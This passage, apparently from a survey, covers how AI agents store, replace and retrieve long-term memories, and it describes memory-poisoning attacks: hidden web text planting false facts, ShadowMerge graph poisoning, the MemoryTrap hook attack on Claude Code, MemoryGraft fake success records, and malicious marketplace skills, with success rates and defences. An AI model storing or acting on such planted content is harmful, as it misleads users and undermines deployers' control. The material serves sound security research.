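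The last row requires more than deleting names. The models in the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues inferred attributes from cues as well as direct statements. A ticket about a night-shift nurse in a small town may identify her without naming her. It is safer for an employee to write a new example than to edit a real ticket.

Short retention makes attacks harder to investigate, because the conversation behind a planted case may have expired by the time the case does damage. The shop could see from the log that ticket 4812 influenced a wrongful refund, but not what the ticket contained. It can reduce this problem by suspending deletion of particular tickets once it suspects an attack, which is easier to justify than keeping every customer's conversation in case one matters.

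Case histories also have to be fully erased when they expire. *FORGETMENOT* found that all five commercial agents it tested still leaked some personal information after a user had deleted it, and summaries or skills built from a case can remain after the case is deleted.

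## Semantic memory: how a claim becomes accepted knowledge and how it is replaced

A stored fact can become false, unlike an accurate ticket, which remains a correct record of what the customer wrote that day. If the shop's memory contains the sentence "the return period is 30 days", that sentence becomes false as soon as the shop shortens the period, and the agent cannot tell this from the wording. The shop therefore has to control which claims the agent accepts as knowledge and when a newer claim replaces an older one.

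The returns policy is curated knowledge, which the returns manager writes and the agent only reads. The agent may also keep a separate store of facts it takes from chats, emails and web pages, such as "Ana prefers email" or "the courier's depot closes at five". A person approves every line of the policy, which takes time and keeps it short. Software adds facts to the separate store, often without anyone checking them, so it grows quickly and collects whatever people say.

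### From a sentence to a stored fact

Suppose Ana writes, "I think the Leeds branch has stopped taking kettles back." Before storing this as a fact, the software has to extract a claim, match it to the right branch, compare it with existing entries and decide whether to accept it.

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for a graph memory, which stores people, places and things as points and the relations between them as links. A language model first turns the message into a short relation, here (Leeds branch, accepts kettle returns, no), which has no place for Ana's "I think". Lin and colleagues cite the PASB test, in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on it less after someone edited the notes.

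Next, the software has to work out that "the Leeds branch" and "Leeds store" are the same place, and that "takes back" and "accepts returns of" are the same relation. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) uses a simpler device called a slot key, which combines a subject with an attribute, such as (Leeds branch, kettle returns). Only one claim can hold a slot, so if the key is too broad, say (Leeds branch, returns), a new rule about kettles will replace an unrelated rule about toasters.

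The comparison should then show that the memory already contains the opposite claim. The software can keep the old claim, replace it, keep both, or hold the new one until a person has reviewed it. Mullick and Tüzün's system bases the choice on how firm the new statement is. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" leaves the old claim active. According to Luo and colleagues, current graph memories don't make this choice but store conflicting values side by side, so the model has to resolve the conflict when it answers.

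*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system with a stricter acceptance step. The system saves the original message before deriving anything from it, then checks each extracted fact against that message. Details such as names, dates and amounts must match exactly. Each fact keeps a link to the message, so an employee can later read Ana's own words and see that she wasn't sure. Joshi adds that this check shows that a source supports the fact, not that the fact is true. If Ana is mistaken, the system can still store her mistake as a fact, with a link to her message.

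### What outdated facts do to answers

A stale fact was true when the agent stored it but no longer is. Old memory can override a fresh observation "because nothing marks it as expired" (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Always-On Agents*, 2026). Similarity search makes this worse, because an old entry may match the wording of a question better than the new one.

Mullick and Tüzün built a test of this problem, LifecycleBench, with 516 questions about 40 invented people whose circumstances change over 18 simulated months. Of the memory systems they compared, A-MEM most often returned a correct fact in its first five results (87.6% of the time), but it also returned the most stale facts. A model that answered from A-MEM's results gave unsupported information in 47.0% of its answers, the highest rate among the systems compared. Better search alone won't solve the problem, because it finds old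 and new values equally well.

### Fading or supersession

Some memory systems deal with age by letting every item lose weight over time. Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, considers this a category error when the item is a fact. One example is NornicDB, a database for AI agents that gives each type of memory a half-life, the time in which an item loses half its weight. With a half-life of h days, the weight after t days is

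w(t) = 2^(−t/h)

| Type of memory | Half-life | Weight after 138 days |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 7 days | about 0.000001 |
| Semantic | 69 days | 0.25 |
| Procedural | 693 days | 0.87 |

After 138 days, or two semantic half-lives, every fact has a quarter of its original weight, whether it is still correct, like a kettle's voltage, or outdated, like a courier's price from before last month's increase.

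Roynard argues that such a formula confuses how recently an agent used a fact with how much the fact is worth. A search may favour recent items when a question requires them, but the stored facts should not fade. They should change only through supersession, in which the system marks a claim as replaced by a newer one and keeps both. Suppose an agent reads that one method of training a model reaches 95% of full quality, and later that a newer method reaches 97%. The second finding improves on the first, but neither it nor the passing of 69 days makes the first false.

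This works only if the newer claim arrives. If the courier never tells the shop about the price rise, nothing supersedes the old entry, and it keeps its full weight for years. A fact that nobody checks does become less reliable, at a speed that depends on the kind of fact. If facts of one kind change at a constant average rate λ, the probability that one of them still holds τ days after the last check is

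P(still true) = e^(−λτ)

For a courier's price that changes about once a year, λ is 1/365 per day, and the probability that the price hasn't changed after 138 days is 69%. For the voltage of a particular kettle model, that probability stays close to 100%, so a single half-life can't be right for both.

Mullick and Tüzün accordingly set a different half-life for each kind of personal fact, from 19 days for someone's identity, including their employer, to 4 days for practical arrangements such as a flight time. A fact's rank falls with age, but the fact isn't deleted, and how often the agent uses it also affects its rank. When they removed the separate rates from one version of their system, its pass rate on LifecycleBench fell from 73% to 66%, and the share of stale results rose from 8% to 16%. The comparison seems to be with one uniform rate, though, so it doesn't show that fading is better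 than no fading.

Another of their experiments also supports Roynard. They stripped the system down to three rules: a newer claim replaces an older one with the same slot key, dated events expire, and retracted claims stay out of the results. The pass rate changed by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The full system halved the share of questions that got an unsupported answer, from 24.2% to 12.0%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. This benefit of sorting facts into kinds did not reappear on a benchmark that other researchers had built. Most of the system's accuracy appears to come from replacement and expiry dates.

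The probability formula also counts time from the last check, not the last retrieval, because confirming the courier's price with the courier makes it more likely to be correct and retrieving it doesn't. For facts that affect money, it is better to use a low probability as a reminder to check than as a reason to rank the entry lower, because ranking it lower could push a rule that still holds out of the search results without anyone noticing.

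### When a fact held and when the agent learned it

Replacing a fact requires more than one date, because the day the fact became true can differ from the day it entered the memory. Database designers call the first valid time and the second transaction time. Graphiti, Zep's graph memory, uses both. According to Roynard, each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the entry and when the system expired it.

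Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 for purchases from March 1, 2026, but the manager doesn't update the policy store until March 10:

| Return period | True from | True until | Entered | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | January 1, 2025 | March 1, 2026 | January 1, 2025 | March 10, 2026 |
| 14 days | March 1, 2026 | no end date | March 10, 2026 | still open |

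A customer who bought a kettle on February 20 brings it back on March 20, 28 days later. The terms in force on the day of purchase apply, so the agent uses the "true" columns, finds a 30-day return period and accepts the return.

Another customer bought a kettle on March 2, and on March 5 the agent told her that she had 30 days to return it. She complains when the shop refuses. To find out what went wrong, an employee uses the "entered" and "closed" columns to reconstruct the memory as it stood on March 5. It contained only the 30-day rule, with no end date, because the manager didn't add one until March 10. The agent had used its memory correctly, and the late update caused the error. If the employee had only the "true" columns, the agent would seem to have ignored a rule that was already there.

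The two axes also separate an outdated fact from one that was never true. Suppose an employee discovers in June that a false entry, "refunds need no receipt", has been in the memory since April. If the employee only supersedes it with the correct rule, the memory will show the false rule as valid from April to June, and the agent may apply it to a dispute about a purchase in May. Instead, the employee has to retract the entry by marking it as never true, and keep the dates on which it was in use so that the shop can find the refunds it affected.

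Software often misses retractions made in conversation. LifecycleBench includes 40 questions about plans that the user had explicitly withdrawn. Fortunate Recall's software detected only 19 of the 40 withdrawals and completely hid the old plan in 2. It still answered 37.5% of the questions correctly, the best result of the systems compared, because the answering model often received both the plan and its cancellation. Mem0, which has no operation for retraction, answered 2.5% correctly.

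### BEAM and the newer scores

Supersession depends on noticing that statements conflict and on using the new value after an update, and the BEAM benchmark tests both skills. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built it from 100 artificial conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens each. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. For most abilities, including these two, human annotators divided the ideal answer into small criteria, and a language model scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.

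The first results were very poor. Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models with as much of the conversation as would fit in the context window, with ordinary retrieval, and with their own memory system. No combination of model and method scored above 5.3% on contradictions at any conversation length. Scores for knowledge updates ranged from 5% to 45%. The models included GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were small or fast versions and are now old.

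Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, repeated the test in November 2026 with GPT-6 Luna on the shortest conversations. They compared seven memory systems, including their own, SoMem, with a model that simply read the full conversation. Four of the eight results show how uneven the progress has been:

| Method | Contradictions | Knowledge updates | All ten abilities |
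|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 25.6% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Mem0 | 30.0% | 58.8% | 49.0% |
| E-mem | 51.6% | 31.3% | 43.4% |
| SoMem | 36.6% | 48.8% | 54.0% |

E-mem had the best score for contradictions and the worst for updates, while Mem0 had the best for updates. Doing well on one may make the other harder. A system that overwrites old values can easily find the current one, but it can't report a conflict with a value it no longer has. A system that keeps everything can report the conflict but has more trouble finding the current value. With only 40 questions per ability, the smaller gaps in the table don't mean much.

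Joshi reports a much higher score for Eywa, 93.21% on contradictions and 81.45% overall on a set of 700 BEAM questions. The tests used different models and conversation lengths, so the gap between Eywa's and SoMem's scores doesn't measure the difference between the two designs. Eywa's score does show that agents with memory can now handle contradictions.

*ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that BEAM can't distinguish a memory system from a model with a very large context window, because that model can read the whole conversation and needs no memory. This is a fair criticism of BEAM as a test of memory design. But in Fu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Luna had the full conversation in its context window and still scored only 25.6% on contradictions. A model may not notice that two statements conflict even when it has both in context.

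### Planting a false fact through a web page or document

An attacker can plant a fact just by writing something that the agent will read. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Syed Hassan Faizan of the security company Forcepoint demonstrates this with a travel assistant. The attacker publishes a page about travel disruption that includes text hidden from human visitors. The assistant's browser tool extracts the hidden text too, and the assistant stores the claim that a certain company is the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user asks what to do about a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

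Faizan's demonstration is a short script in which fixed rules stand in for the agent, so it shows the route the attack takes but doesn't measure how often it would work on a real product. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that are already trying something similar. They hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites so that a user's click will plant a lasting instruction in the user's assistant and influence what it recommends.

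*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such attacks work. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, but can't see the memory or take part in later conversations. The study used one reusable attack text with 700 combinations of document and false memory, and tested three stages separately: whether the assistant stored the false memory, whether a later search retrieved it, and whether the assistant acted on it once retrieved. The table shows the results for false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, when the later request was on a related topic.

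| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The last column is a conditional rate, like the best-known figure for InjecMEM among the attacks on case records. Multiplying across the rows gives a rough estimate of the whole attack's success rate, which is about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pulipaka and colleagues' own combined rates ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across six models. For false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, the range was 41.0% to 73.9%. When the later request was on an unrelated topic, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

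Low storage rates were the main protection in these results, because almost every false memory that was stored came back when the topic arose. How often a model stores false memories also depends on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory about preferences in a set-up that resembled OpenAI's, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

The researchers also tried the attack on live products. It planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the figures show that the products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a random attempt would work. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have also poisoned Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot in demonstrations.

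### Planting a false relation in a shared graph

ShadowMerge, the attack by Luo and colleagues, exploits the matching step. The attacker has an ordinary account on a service whose users share one graph memory, and sends a single message. The attacker words it so that the software extracts a relation with the same subject and type as a true one but a different value. In one medical example, the true relation is that raising nitric oxide is crucial to a drug's effect, and the planted one is that it is not. The software attaches both to the same point in the graph, so another user's question about nitric oxide retrieves both.

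Across medical questions, shopping and office tools, the attack produced the attacker's answer 93.8% of the time. The planted relation entered the graph in 95.8% of cases, and the system retrieved it for the target question in 94.8%. Once the model received the planted relation, it almost always used it instead of the true one, so nearly all the failures happened earlier, during storage or retrieval. Performance on unrelated questions was 97.3%, compared with 98.4% without an attack.

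The test favoured the attacker in one respect. Before each attack, the researchers added 20 unrelated exchanges to the memory but only one about the target subject. Doubling the number of unrelated exchanges made little difference, but the researchers didn't test a fact that dozens of users had confirmed. Correct examples on the same subject gave the most protection for case records, and the same may be true for facts.

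### Why a plausible lie passes the filter

A content filter checks text for signs of an attack, such as commands or suspicious addresses. This works to some extent against text that pushes the assistant to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues added automatically refined instructions not to form memories from outside documents, which cut the storage rate for false preferences on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. The rate rose to 64.6% when they let the attack adapt to the defence.

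Plain false statements, which contain no command to catch, can work too. Luo and colleagues tested some as a comparison, with none of their own refinements, and these succeeded 28.9% of the time. When they had a model reword each ShadowMerge message before storage, the average success rate didn't change, because a faithful rewording keeps the false claim.

Faizan proposes a more complex filter that adds up points for several warning signs. Here is how it would score two emails to the shop, one false and one true. The first says that a new kettle has a five-year guarantee, when it has a one-year guarantee. In the second, the shop's courier gives a new returns address and asks staff to use it from now on.

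| Warning sign | Points | False guarantee | Courier's true notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to remember or always do something | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Introduces an unfamiliar contact | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Contradicts an existing entry | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Changes vendor or payment details | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 0 | 120 |

The false claim gets no points because the kettle is new and the memory contains nothing for it to contradict, while the true claim gets the maximum. Real changes to a business often look like attacks, since both involve something new and require people to act differently. Faizan's filter also uses the source's reputation, which is the sign most likely to distinguish these two emails.

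### Deciding who may establish a fact

How much to trust a source depends on what the claim is about. Ana is the best source for her own address, but has no authority over the returns policy. The shop could therefore accept what customers write about themselves, for use only in their own chats, and let only the returns manager change facts that affect everyone, such as the policy, which every chat reads but almost nobody needs to edit. This would stop ShadowMerge at the first step, because that attack needs a message from an ordinary account to become a shared fact. It would not stop an attacker who deceives the manager, or one who uses a document to plant a false preference in a user's own memory.

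Each fact also needs a link to its evidence. In SoMem, every statement has a footnote with the date of the event and the original messages behind it, and the software rejects an edit if a footnote doesn't lead to a source. The links improve answers as well as security. When Fu and colleagues cut off access to the original messages, accuracy on another benchmark fell by more than when they cut off access to the organised notes. A claim from a planted web page can have a valid footnote, so the link helps only if a person or program checks what kind of source it leads to.

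When a new claim contradicts an old one, Faizan recommends holding it until the user confirms it. Leaving both claims active and relying on the model to mention the conflict is less safe. Mullick and Tüzün tried this for uncertain changes, and one of their two answering models, Kimi K2.5, tended to pick one value when it should have declined to choose. Holding claims takes someone's time, so the shop might do this only for entries that affect payments, contacts or policy.

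Memory systems need to limit who can supersede a claim, just as they need to limit who can correct a ticket. Otherwise, an attacker could remove a true fact from use by contradicting it. A safer rule lets a new claim replace an older one only if the new claim's source has at least as much authority over the subject as the older claim's source. The customer's claim that "refunds need no receipt" could then never close an entry that the manager wrote, even if the customer's claim was newer.

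These controls also keep out true information. In Mullick and Tüzün's test on BEAM conversations of about a million tokens, their system answered 33 of 70 questions about updated facts correctly with supersession and the other rules switched on, and 43 with them switched off. The two versions disagreed on 12 questions, and in 10 of them the software had used too broad a slot key and deactivated the entry that held the current value. Narrower keys would recover some of these facts but also let more outdated ones through. Keeping superseded entries lets an employee reverse the damage by reactivating them.

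The downside of strict source rules is harder to measure. Pulipaka and colleagues checked that two of their defences still let users save a memory by asking for it directly, but an assistant that refuses to learn anything from documents also misses the true facts in them. Ana's remark about the Leeds branch, for example, may well be true, but if only the manager can establish facts about branches, the agent will keep sending customers there with their kettles until the manager hears about it. The shop could store her remark as an unconfirmed report, with her words and the date. The agent could then suggest that customers call the branch before travelling, but it could not use the report to refuse a return.

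## Procedural memory: stored skills and standing instructions

If a customer's false claim about receipts enters the shop's policy store, the model still has to read it and decide what to do, whereas a refund script that has lost its receipt check pays without that step. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues called writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing to the other long-term stores because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions, but they had no measurements to support this. Since then, agents have begun to download skills from public marketplaces and write their own, and researchers have attacked both kinds.

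### Weighing a fact and running a procedure

A retrieved fact reaches the model as one piece of text among several, so the model can compare it with the rest and disregard it. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. They planted harmful memories in 310 cases and ran each case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the planted memory stayed in the store in 84.2% of cases, and the agent later recalled it in 76.1%, but it influenced the agent's decisions in only 53.7%. The agents disregarded about three in ten of the planted memories they recalled. Some of these memories were instructions, such as a rule to share a homeowner's camera details with an after-sales group, so the share for plain facts may differ.

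A script doesn't give the model that opportunity. Once the agent calls it, the computer runs every line with the agent's permissions. A skill written in ordinary language falls in between. The model interprets it along the way, but has less reason to check it because it arrives as instructions.

A false fact can still do as much harm as a bad procedure if a procedure relies on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a supplier's PDF with payment details that are valid only until June 30. The agent stores the details as a preference and leaves out the date. On July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account, although its procedure for paying invoices is correct.

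The same could happen at the invented shop if its refund script looked up the receipt rule in the policy store, so that the returns manager could change the rule without a programmer. A false entry that refunds need no receipt would then switch off the check for every customer, just as deleting the line from the script would. Someone reviewing the script would find nothing wrong with it. The shop therefore has to protect any fact that a script reads automatically as carefully as the script itself.

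### The forms a procedure can take

Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, searched its library of programs by embedding when it faced a new task, much as other agents search past cases. At the time, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions. Agents like Voyager could only add new ways of acting on the outside world.

The common form today is a packaged skill, which *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes helper scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in its programming agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's command-line agents also support it. Within three months, community registries listed more than 98,000 skills.

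An instruction file is simpler because the program loads it at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Its contents apply to every task. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md is one such file, and it could have kept Summer Yue's instruction safe from compaction. The file may mix facts, preferences and orders. Lin and colleagues point out that a fact and a skill can both be stored as text, so the file format doesn't show which type of memory an entry belongs to.

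Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, propose storing procedures as a graph of goals and their prerequisites. In the shop's graph, "pay the refund" would depend on "check the receipt", and the program could reject a payment the agent proposed too early. But a language model usually has to build the graph from written documentation, and language models make mistakes about the order of steps, so Leung and colleagues advise treating each graph as a hypothesis until someone has verified it.

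The last form is the model's weights.

### How an agent finds, loads and runs a skill

An agent with hundreds of skills can't keep them all in its context window. It usually sees short descriptions of the skills or searches for them by meaning. *Synthesizing Procedural Memory* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with only the names of the available applications and two commands, one to search for functions and one to load them. When the agent searched for a way to fetch emails and found only functions for attachments, it tried broader terms until it found what it needed.

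In the shop, a customer's complaint about a kettle might match a skill described as "handle returns of faulty goods". The program copies the skill's instructions into the context window, and the model follows them. If they call for the refund script, the agent runs it.

Each step gives the skill's author some influence. The description affects which tasks the agent uses the skill for, so an attacker benefits from writing a broad one. The instructions can influence the model before any code runs, so a scan of the scripts alone can miss an attack. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), skills run with all of the agent's credentials, which gives their scripts considerable power, and they have no formal statement of their requirements or side effects. Ordinary software packages usually come with at least some of that information.

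### What audits of skill marketplaces found

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 showed at least one warning sign. After reviewing these by hand, they confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. One was a supposed calculator that gave its publisher remote control of the user's computer.

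A single actor published 54.1% of the malicious skills, most of them templated imitations of known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing anything harmful would have passed.

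ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, had a more serious problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which Koi Security disclosed on February 1, 2026. By February 5, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. To publish on ClawHub, they needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

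Other counts for ClawHub are lower. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 skills confirmed by hand, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports 703. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats an estimate of more than 800, roughly 20% of the registry at the time. These counts can't be added together, because they probably overlap and rest on different standards of proof. The 20% figure is also out of date, because by March ClawHub had 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

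Most of the attacks were unsophisticated. In *MalSkillBench*'s collection, 607 of the 703 skills advertised a useful function but told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *MalSkillBench* describes most of the collection as conventional malware presented as a skill. In June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity service reported a similar case, in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" had tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

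Users can't yet rely on automated scanners to avoid such skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), one scanner advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it analysed. A user unwilling to give up that many skills could get used to ignoring the advice and might then ignore a correct warning.

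It is also hard to decide which skills count as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) distinguishes skills that announce a harmful purpose, skills that hide one (it found 82), and security-testing tools that are offensive by design but don't attack their user. Even a skill that announces its harmful purpose can be dangerous to someone who would never choose it, because a harmless-looking skill can include instructions for the agent to download it.

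### MemoryTrap and the files that load at every start

Reloading an instruction file at every start protects a user's rules from compaction, but it also preserves anything an attacker adds to the file. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code with an attack they called MemoryTrap.

The attack begins when someone opens a code repository that the attacker has prepared. In the demonstration, the user asked Claude Code to set up the repository and agreed when the agent offered to install the software packages it needed. Package installers can run their own code, and this one changed files outside the project. It replaced the agent's memory files for all the user's projects and altered a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment. This hook ran before every prompt and added its output to the context.

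The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, where text has the developer's authority. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a source file that other people could read and gave no warning. The change persisted across projects, sessions and restarts.

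Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls this the right fix for the attack path the team found. The change lowers the authority of a planted entry but doesn't stop an installer from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user on the machine, including scripts that run as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

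The case for that position is reasonable, since an attacker who can run code as the user can steal files even without an agent. But a planted memory is harder to notice than ordinary malware because its effects look like the assistant's own advice, and it remains after the package is removed. A program could reduce this risk by asking the user to approve changes to instruction files and by storing those files where an installer can't write to them.

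Project settings can be dangerous in the same way. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's configuration files run commands and steal access keys when a user opened the repository. Such a file is a procedure for the agent, although a user might think of it as a list of preferences.

Cisco's Idan Habler argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that organisations often assume a memory entry is accurate because it has persisted. Habler recommends recording each entry's source, giving it an expiry date and requiring explicit authorisation, as a company would for passwords and system settings.

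### Planted successes

An attacker can also present a harmful method as a record of something that worked. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked a data-analysis agent that reuses its past successes as examples. The attacker places a document, such as a project's README file, where the agent will read it. The attack also requires the agent to run code it finds in documents, which is a considerable assumption. That code creates a store of supposedly successful cases, some of which recommend shortcuts such as skipping data checks and marking the result as valid.

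Srivastava and He tested an agent with a store of 110 records, 10 of them harmful. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were harmful, although harmful records made up only 9% of the store. The researchers had written the harmful records to resemble common requests. The agent also combined the top three results from each of two searches, one matching words and one matching meaning, so a harmful record needed to rank highly in only one.

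The 47.9% is a share of retrieved records. The experiment didn't measure how often the agent followed them, and that rate can be very different. In the benchmark *MemoryDojo*, one memory system used with the model GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted text every time, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 15.09% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the same system retrieved the text less often (72.21% of the time), but the attacker succeeded more often (46.26%).

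### Comparing the ways into memory

MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, allows a more direct test of the claim that procedural memory is riskier. It covers four channels through which text enters long-term memory: the agent may obey a direct instruction to save something, apply a general rule about what is worth keeping, summarise a long session, or turn a completed task into a skill. The attacker controls only material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

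The researchers tested 3,240 cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The table shows how often the agents stored the planted item and how often a stored item affected a later session.

| What the attacker plants | Write channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | Direct instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
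| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Direct instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated many times | Session summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| A plausible false fact | General rule | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| A false record of a past success | General rule | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A harmful step in a new skill | Task turned into a skill | No such channel | No such channel | 58.33% | 61.67% |

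On Hermes, the harmful skill was harder to plant than the false fact or the false success, but the agent used it more often afterwards. Multiplying the planting rate by the rate of later use gives an overall success rate of about 36% for the skill, 27% for the fact and 26% for the false success. These results moderately support the claim by Sumers and colleagues.

The success rate differed far more between the two agents than between types of memory. The false fact succeeded about 27% of the time on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Hermes saves more readily and puts its stored memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads memories only when the agent searches for them. For a company choosing between these designs, the choice of agent would affect risk more than which type of memory holds an entry.

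The benchmark also doesn't measure how much damage each attack does. All the tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some the hostile text came in a labelled block instead of through a real tool. Within those limits, the results suggest that procedures aren't especially easy to plant, but agents act on them more readily than on facts. The damage depends on the agent's permissions and on how many tasks use the procedure.

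Hermes has a further weakness because it revises its skills as it uses them. It treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step can become more firmly established with each use. It also writes new skills without first checking their contents. Existing filters offer only partial protection. The best of the four detectors in the study caught 84.44% of attacks that had visible signs such as commands, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary content, which include planted skills.

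### When a correct skill stops being correct

A skill can also cause harm without an attacker or any change to its text. Suppose the shop's payment company accepts amounts in pence, so the refund script sends 3,000 for a £30 kettle. The company then switches to pounds. The script still sends 3,000, and the customer receives £3,000.

Researchers call this skill drift. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem as an agent replaying a skill from one successful task in a situation it no longer fits. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, says that most current systems cannot detect drift early and that attackers can exploit it by changing something the skill depends on, without touching the skill. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) adds that a stored skill for calling an outside service may fail silently when the service changes. The shop's problem took longer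 to notice because the script didn't crash.

One remedy is to write down what each skill assumes about its surroundings and check those assumptions regularly. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, which extracts a list of these assumptions, called a contract, from each skill. Checks without a contract gave false alarms 40% of the time. SkillGuard gave none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and on live skills 86% of its warnings were correct by a conservative count. Knowing which assumption had failed also raised the share of repairs that succeeded in one round from 10% to 78%.

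But a contract only catches a change if it includes the assumption that the change breaks. A check that the payment company still accepts a field called "amount" would pass after the switch to pounds, so the shop's contract would also need to state the unit.

Repairing a skill can also cause drift. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly edited their skills and found that some updates fixed a real failure but weakened something that had worked before. Others fitted a general rule too closely to the latest case or filled the skill with incidental details.

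### Naming the author, and what a signature proves

The first control is a record of who wrote the skill. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of 163 skills for research agents, 159 name an author. A name is useful only if someone has verified it, which ClawHub did not do for the accounts behind ClawHavoc. When an agent writes its own skill, the record has to identify the user and the material behind it, as it does for a ticket. (The next section covers how agents turn past cases into skills.)

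A digital signature ties the record to the contents. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. Srivastava and He propose this as a defence against MemoryGraft. After the agent completes and validates a task, it would sign the record:

σ = Sign(H(q ∥ R_q), K_priv)

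Here q is the request, R_q is the record of what the agent did, ∥ joins the two texts, H computes the hash and K_priv is the agent's private key. At retrieval, the program would discard any record without a valid signature σ. The attacker has no key, so a record that arrived in a README file would fail the check. Srivastava and He did not test the idea, and it wouldn't stop the skill attack in MPBench, where the agent itself writes the harmful skill after completing a task and so would sign it.

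A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact contents. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest, that the skill is safe, or that the skill still suits its surroundings. It also covers only what is in the package. Most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*'s collection included instructions for the user or agent to install something else first. A signature on such a skill would confirm that the download instruction was genuine, but the publisher could change the download at any time.

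Public registries could make signatures more useful by linking keys to verified accounts and keeping a public log of every release. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists both as future work.

### Review and testing

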